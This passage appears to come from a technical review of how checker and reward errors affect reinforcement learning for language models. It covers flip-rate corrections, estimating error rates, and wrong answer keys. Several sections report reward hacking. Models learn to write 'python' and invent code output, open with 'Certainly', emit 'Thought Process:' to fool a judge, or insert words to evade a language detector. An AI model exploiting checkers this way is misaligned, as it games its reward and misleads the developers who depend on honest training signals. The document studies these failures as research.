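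The correction raised accuracy in all ten noisy GSM8K settings and all six on MATH. At J = 0.3, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 31.6 percent, closing about a quarter of the gap to the clean score.

### The KL penalty and the missing clipping

These losses are larger than those in most other flipping experiments. Gupta and Joshi suggest that they are partly due to the setup, which used runs of fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping of the probability ratios.

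How much the penalty matters depends on the theory. In the model of El Mansouri and colleagues, GRPO ends with the log-odds of a correct answer J/(βσ̃) above those of the reference model. The same argument for Dr. GRPO gives J/β. They used β = 0.01, so at J = 0.1 the log-odds rise by 10, which takes a question from 30 percent solved to more than 99.9 percent. By this formula, the penalty barely lowers final accuracy. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the penalty weakens less than the reward term near a perfect score. With the same β and no division by σ̃, that equation ends at about 96 percent with clean rewards and 74 percent at J = 0.1. Training without the penalty, once with clean rewards and once with noisy ones, would help decide between the two theories.

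El Mansouri and colleagues tested clipping more directly by training Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K for 50 steps with several clipping rules. Their table compares no clipping with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the usual values in PPO.

| J | No clipping, uncorrected | Corrected | PPO clipping, uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 51.3% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
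| 0.3 | 41.8% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 56.2% |

Clipping alone raised the uncorrected scores by 5.7 to 6.8 points, about as much as the correction did without clipping. Using both raised scores more than using either alone. A much tighter clipping limit lowered most scores and almost eliminated the correction's benefit, and at J = 0.3 the corrected run scored 1.2 points lower than the uncorrected one. All the ablation's runs used noisy rewards, so they don't show whether clipping closes the gap to clean training.

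### Why the gains are hard to interpret

With Dr. GRPO and one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction only multiplies the advantages by 1/J. The optimizer was AdamW, which should cancel most of the effect of this scaling. Yet at J = 0.8, where the multiplier is 1.25, Llama-3.2-1B gained more than 10 points.

The corrected runs of this model also beat its clean run by up to 5.4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction prevents overfitting by acting as regularization. A simpler possibility is that this model trains better with larger advantages, which would have improved the clean run too. Larger advantages could help, for example, because the gradient's length was capped at 1. They make gradients reach that cap more often, which limits the influence of batches with unusually large gradients. Training clean and noisy runs with a range of multipliers would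 show whether 1/J works better than other values.

El Mansouri and colleagues' GRPO experiments happen to show how much accuracy varies by chance. In one setting, they corrected the rewards and then divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which gives exactly the same advantages as no correction. Accuracy should therefore have matched that of the uncorrected runs, but it differed by 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points in three comparisons. They read the 3.7-point drop as a sign that correcting the mean alone does harm, although by their own argument the correction cancels out and can't have had any effect. Dividing by √Z beat no correction by 2.2 to 2.8 points in the same comparisons, which is less than the largest difference between equivalent runs.

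The corrected Dr. GRPO runs did better in nearly every setting, which is hard to explain by chance alone. The individual gains are still uncertain, especially because each setting was run with one fixed seed.

### Estimating the flip rates of a real checker

Outside an experiment, nobody knows the error rates in advance. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate them on 20 percent of the training questions. They take the reference answers, spoil half of them by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, and count how often the reward model accepts a spoiled answer or rejects an intact one. On GSM8K this gives about 747 spoiled answers and 747 intact ones.

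They then trained on the remaining questions with the reward model's verdicts. The Dr. GRPO results below show accuracy without correction before the arrow and with correction after it.

| Reward model and task | Estimated J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2% | 52.5 → 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9% | 64.0 → 68.5% |
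| RM-Mistral-7B, APPS programming problems | 0.24 | 9.0 → 10.5% | 8.6 → 8.7% |

The gains reach 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. AceMath-7B-RM has the higher J on GSM8K, but both models learned less from it than from the other reward model. AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39 percent of intact answers and accepted only 2 percent of spoiled ones. The 2 percent may understate how often it accepts wrong answers during training, because a changed number in a reference solution is probably easier to spot than a mistake the model makes in its own words. Both rates can also shift as the model's answers change, which a single estimate from before training would miss.

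### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues derived a second method that needs only the false-negative rate. Their forward correction gives each response's log-probability gradient a weight chosen so that the expected update points in the clean direction. The simplest weights with this property are FN for a rewarded response and FN − 1 for an unrewarded one. A correct response then has an average weight of

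(1 − FN) · FN + FN · (FN − 1) = 0,

and a wrong response has an average weight of

FP · FN + (1 − FP)(FN − 1) = −J.

With the forward correction, the model learns by making wrong responses less likely, and the false-positive rate affects only the speed of learning. At p = 0.4, the forward correction uses weights of 0.4 and −0.6, whereas the backward correction uses 3 and −2. The forward correction therefore restores the direction of the gradient but not its size.

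These weights equal the observed reward minus the constant 1 − FN. In a plain policy gradient, this constant acts as a baseline, so under random errors the expected update is the same as without a correction. Any benefit must come from a change in variance or from how the weights interact with the rest of GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that both of Cai's corrections are applied after group normalization, which would cancel them if they were applied first. They describe El Mansouri's method the same way, but it corrects the rewards before centering and avoids the cancellation by changing the divisor.

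Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved mathematical reasoning under synthetic noise. The forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise, which is consistent with its smaller weights. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker's false negatives depended on the answer's format, the model scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang found that the correction failed on wrong answer keys, even though they supplied the true error rates.

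The gains with real checkers may be smaller because there was little to correct. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct responses and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.50.

To track the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck about 10 percent of the responses that the rule-based checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 180 of 1,000 responses, and the small model finds 2 correct ones among 82 of the 820 rejections. That suggests the checker wrongly rejected about 20 responses, for a false-negative rate of 20/(180 + 20), or 10 percent. An estimate based on only two responses is very rough, so it needs to be pooled over many batches. It also assumes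 that the accepted responses are correct and that the small model's rechecks are accurate.

### Trusting lopsided groups less

Shen and colleagues use a known flip rate for a different purpose. Their method, S-GRPO, does not try to restore the clean gradient on average. It multiplies each group's normalized advantages by the weight that minimizes the expected squared error between them and the clean ones. The best weight is the correlation between observed and clean rewards,

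w = (1 − 2p) · σ/σ̃,

with the clean solve rate estimated from the group as (observed mean − p)/(1 − 2p). This is the same factor by which flips already shrink GRPO's expected gradient. S-GRPO applies it a second time, whereas the √Z method divides by it. For a question solved 10 percent of the time at p = 0.2, the large-group multiplier is 0.41 with S-GRPO and 2.4 with √Z.

Dividing by √Z is meant to give the right average but increases variance, whereas S-GRPO reduces the signal from hard questions to avoid updates that are mostly noise. In a group of eight responses with an assumed p of 0.1, the S-GRPO weight is 0.80 when four are rewarded, 0.72 when two are, and 0.42 when one is. At p = 0.15, a group with one rewarded response gets zero weight, since flips alone would produce 1.2 rewards on average.

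With injected response-wise flips, S-GRPO learned faster than standard GRPO at p = 0.1 and kept learning at p = 0.2, where standard GRPO stalled. These gains are better evidence of a real benefit than the same gains from a uniform rescaling would be, because S-GRPO changes which groups contribute most to the update.

S-GRPO also helped without injected flips. Shen and colleagues treated p as the chance that a response's reward doesn't match the quality of its reasoning, for example when flawed steps lead to the right answer. Averaged over four mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct scored 46.3 percent with GRPO, 47.3 with Dr. GRPO and 49.7 with S-GRPO. Like S-GRPO, Dr. GRPO gives balanced groups more weight, but it needs no p, so part of the gain may have little to do with noise. Each score averages the three checkpoints that did best on the test problems, which favors runs whose scores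 fluctuate.

### Near one half, and with the wrong p

If the true flip rate is p and the correction uses an estimate q, the average gap between correct and wrong responses becomes (1 − 2p)/(1 − 2q) instead of 1. At p = 0.2, an estimate of 0.3 makes the gradient 1.5 times the correct size, and an estimate of 0.1 makes it 0.75 times the correct size. Both errors have the same effect as a modest change in the learning rate. At p = 0.45, an estimate of either 0.49 or 0.51 makes the gradient five times too large, and 0.51 also reverses its direction.

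The forward correction is safer here. Its weights approach 0.5 and −0.5 as p nears one half, and in the simple form above a wrong false-negative rate only shifts the baseline. But the signal still shrinks to zero. At p = 0.4, S-GRPO keeps only groups of eight with exactly four rewards, and gives them a weight of 0.2. Assuming too high a flip rate therefore gives zero weight to hard questions the model could have learned from.

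J is also harder to estimate when it is close to zero, which is where the backward correction most needs an accurate estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that about 876/J² examples of each kind are enough to estimate J to within 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. For symmetric flips, that is roughly 2,400 at p = 0.2, 22,000 at p = 0.4 and 88,000 at p = 0.45. These bounds are cautious, and typical errors are smaller. Even so, with 747 examples of each kind and a true flip rate of 0.49, the estimated J would be negative about 22 percent of the time, and the correction would then train the model toward wrong answers.

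## Checker errors that do not behave like random flips

The factor 1 − 2p holds when the chance of a reward error depends only on whether the response is correct. Many real checkers break this condition by making the same mistake whenever a response has a certain feature or a certain question comes up, and a model can learn from these repeated mistakes.

### A keyword that always earns the reward

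Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checker errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 from Reasoning Gym, a library of automatically generated problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four responses per question and never repeating a question. They started from an exact checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums, scored by the exact checker.

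| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong responses at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
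| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen lost at most 3.4 points from random errors. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct responses, so the claim that random errors only delay learning describes Qwen better than OLMo, at least within 500 steps.

The two keywords had such different effects because models answered differently depending on which one they learned. Models that learned to write "python" produced code without running it and then made up the output, while those that learned to open with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. The "Certainly" models' accuracy stalled because nearly every response soon earned the reward, leaving almost no differences in reward to learn from. The rule that accepted approximate answers had the same effect, and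 its false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50.

The collapse with "python" also occurred in repeated runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why J does not predict the collapse

A checker that accepts every response containing "python" never rejects a correct one, so its false-negative rate is zero. J then equals 1 minus the false-positive rate, which cannot be negative. Under the theory for random errors, the model should learn slowly or not at all, but should not get worse.

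Suppose 10 percent of a model's responses contain code, and 5 percent of those are correct, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The checker accepts all responses with code and judges the others correctly. About 12 percent of wrong responses then receive the reward, so J is 0.88. The mean reward is 0.28, which gives every response with code an advantage of +0.72. If the checker instead accepted 12 percent of wrong responses at random, J would be the same, but responses with code would receive an average reward of only 0.16. Their average advantage would be −0.12, and training would make them rarer.

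J also changes during training. As code spreads, a growing share of wrong responses contains it, and J falls from 0.88 toward 0.

Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 three-word trigger phrases, one per run, to find out which are dangerous. For each phrase they calculated a "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing it would get from the exact checker. Common phrases with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive value led to a plateau. "Reason step by", a fragment of the prompt, appeared in 12.8 percent of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the sum, and its accuracy fell to 2 percent. OLMo solved about 16 percent of the sums at the start, so at most 15 percent of its wrong responses could have contained the phrase, and J began at about 0.85 or higher.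 With random false positives at a rate of 50 percent, J is only 0.5, yet the same model ended at 87.4 percent accuracy.

The phrase "let me verify", which was rarer but had a similar conditional advantage, did almost no harm. It appeared in 5.9 percent of responses at the start, and the model reached 89 percent accuracy without using it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it.

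The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 50 percent of the time, training was close to normal, probably because calculating the answer earns reward more often than the trigger once it succeeds more than half the time. At 80 percent, training was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy first fell and then recovered from about step 100.

When false negatives are systematic, J can greatly underestimate how well training will work. In another experiment, the checker rejected every response in English, so J started near zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses, which had the same effect. Both models could avoid the error while still answering correctly, so it only delayed learning. If a checker instead rejected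 every answer to a class of questions, the model would learn nothing from those questions.

### How accepted errors spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a general condition for this kind of spread. They assume a fixed checker that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones, and a model that follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let C, E and R be the directions of weight change that most increase the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, respectively. Then q grows exactly when

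(E − C) · (C − R) + q‖E − C‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct responses. In the sums, for instance, a change toward confident, complete-looking answers might do both. If the term is negative, learning to be correct works against the errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. Errors that already make up much of the accepted output therefore get more reinforcement, which can start a feedback loop.

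The model can't learn to exploit random checker errors as it can systematic ones, because any weight change that makes a wrongly accepted response more likely also makes rejected wrong responses of the same kind more likely.

Accuracy can rise even when q rises. If the checker accepts 40 percent of responses and a quarter of those are wrong (q = 1/4), 30 percent of all responses are correct. If acceptance then rises to 80 percent, the reward doubles. Accuracy rises to 40 percent if q has risen to 1/2, but falls to 20 percent if q has risen to 3/4.

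Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the record contains only the checker's verdicts and looks the same whether or not the accepted responses are correct. Detecting it requires auditing a sample of those responses by other means. Egashira and colleagues tried the more demanding remedy of using the exact checker for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to make runs that would have plateaued improve late instead, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step in two.

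### Permanently wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key repeats the same error each time the question is used, unlike a random flip that is redrawn on every pass. In the earlier example, where the answer is 12 but the key has 15, suppose the model answers 12 in 40 percent of its responses, 15 in 30 percent and something else in the rest. The mean reward is 0.3, so responses ending in 15 have an advantage of +0.7 and all others, including the correct ones, have −0.3. Every pass therefore pushes the model toward 15. On this question the false-negative rate is 1 and the false-positive rate is 0.5, so J is −0.5.

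Zhu and Kang tested such keys on mathematics problems, starting from a dataset in which Shao and colleagues had replaced the keys with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training the same model on this dataset had raised its MATH-500 score almost as much as training on correct keys, which looked like strong evidence that reward errors hardly matter.

But when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys at random, they found that 8 were correct, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the original comparison had missed an equivalent form. To remove such keys, they used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the keys using a standard mathematics checker, and had GPT-5 judge the remaining cases. This removed 16.4 percent of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. A manual review of 100 of those keys found no correct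 answers among them.

When trained with all keys wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another high-school competition, than the model trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than it had before training.

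The average training reward was 149 percent higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes, which it could easily repeat. The model's answers also became less varied, and its solutions became shorter.

Zhu and Kang then mixed wrong and correct keys. The average loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100 percent. They conclude that there is no safe threshold. The steady trend supports this, but the 1.5-point loss is weak evidence by itself, because runs in several of the flipping experiments varied by at least that much by chance.

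None of the five modified algorithms tested fully made up for wrong answer keys. With 50 percent of the keys wrong, they ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO with correct keys. One was Cai's forward correction, which applies the same rule to every question and so does not distinguish a question where 15 is a mistake from one where 12 is the right answer.

Naturally occurring errors had the same effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 of them, or 62 percent, needed correction. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

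### Wrong keys the model never produces

A wrong key can mislead a model only if the model sometimes gives that answer. If the key in the example were 7,310 and no response ended in 7,310, no response would earn a reward and the question would contribute nothing to training. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such a key inactive. They call a wrong key active if the model has some chance of producing it.

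They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced different shares of the answer keys. For inactive errors, they used strings the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers from the model's own responses during training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of other subjects. The untrained model scored 24.8 percent on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7 percent on the other tests.

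| Wrong keys | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

With 90 percent inactive keys, the model still gained 11.4 points in mathematics from the 80 problems whose keys were intact. With 90 percent active keys, it ended below its starting score. The gap was less regular at lower percentages, and at 50 percent it was only 0.6 points in mathematics. Active errors hurt performance more consistently in the other subjects. Because the active keys came from the model's current responses, a question's wrong key could change between passes, unlike a fixed mistake in a dataset.

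One result of Zhu and Kang seems to contradict this picture. They also trained on random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, most of which the model would rarely produce. This training lowered accuracy to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, rather than leaving it unchanged. A possible explanation is that the model occasionally matched a key by chance. When every key is random, only these matches earn a reward, and standard GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, so training would encourage guessing most strongly. One could test this by replacing the numbers with strings that no response can match.

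Wrong keys also do less harm early in training than later. With half of the keys wrong, Yang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the model's most common answer at first rose at a similar rate on questions with right and wrong keys. All questions share the same weights, so better reasoning learned on some carries over to others. The questions with wrong keys fell behind later. During the early period, Yang and colleagues replaced a key with the model's most common answer if that answer was stable and becoming more common. At 50 percent active errors, this raised average mathematics accuracy from 35.5 to 41.9 percent.

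### How real checkers err

Programs that match answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. According to studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics response, they are right at least 99 percent of the time, but they accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct responses. On general science questions, they accept 35 to 58 percent of correct responses.

A checker's settings matter as much as its software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their value and gave them to four checker configurations. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites, and two configurations of one library disagreed on almost half. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. A model can usually learn to avoid errors like these,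 as Qwen and OLMo did with the formula marker.

Unit tests and language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, wrongly accepted a single symbol or a generic opening phrase 80.6 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6 percent of the time. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". This is the same kind of collapse as in the "python" case, except that nobody planted the trigger.

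Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their MBPP experiment with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation reward was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, validation reward peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The weaker judge failed even though both judges recognized more than 90 percent of correct results. Each judge had only one run and scored a different model's outputs, so the comparison does not show which of the weaker judge's errors caused the failure.

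Errors also cluster within groups, because responses to the same question often write the answer in the same form. For groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between the checker errors in a group. A standard formula from survey research converts this to an effective number of independent responses:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7.

The correlation was near zero for answers with units and about 0.69 for answers with square roots. Part of the correlation may come from the questions rather than the checker, since hard questions can have more errors in all their responses. Clustering is not necessarily bad for GRPO. If the checker rejects every correct response in a group, the model learns nothing from that question in that step, but it isn't pushed in the wrong direction.

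### "Good enough" or "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect checker good enough, while Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two findings by noting that the studies examined different errors. Plesner and colleagues state that their redrawn flips do not model a checker's persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang's answer keys were wrong in the same way every time, and the model already tended to give the same wrong answers.

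Checker errors that recur on the same programs do not always harm training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about 100 additional tests per problem instead. The original tests accept the same faulty programs every time, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. After 400 steps, with five runs per condition, accuracy on other problems was 0.2 points lower with the original tests than with the larger test set, and the 95 percent upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points.

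Zhang found that the share of faulty programs among the rewarded ones did not grow during training, and that the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong, which also limited the damage. The damage was probably limited too because each faulty program earned a reward on just one problem. By contrast, "Python" earned a reward on every question, so every question reinforced the same habit.

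Random errors can also be harmful. El Mansouri and colleagues measured large performance losses from them, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that sampling more responses per question did not close the gap to clean training in their runs.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different error rates. Zhu and Kang measured a 1.5-point loss with 10 percent wrong keys. Plesner and colleagues measured a 0.6-point loss with 10 percent question-wise flips, and their confidence interval extends to 3.0. These results are compatible, although the tasks differ. The word "destructive" fits the results with 100 percent wrong keys much better, and no flipping experiment found tolerance close to that rate.

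At an error rate of 50 percent, wrong answer keys do less harm than random flips. Flipping half of all rewards at random removes the signal from every question. If half of the keys are wrong, the other half of the questions still reward correct answers, and inactive wrong keys add no opposing gradient. In general, a share w of inactive wrong keys leaves the clean gradient intact on 1 − w of the questions, whereas a flip rate of p scales every question's clean gradient by 1 − 2p. Active wrong keys also reinforce particular mistakes, with an effect that depends on how often the model makes them.

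A direct comparison would train the same model on the same questions in three ways: with fixed wrong keys, with wrong keys redrawn on every pass, and with random flips that produce the same average false-positive and false-negative rates. The runs would need many passes through the data, because a single pass uses each wrong key only once.
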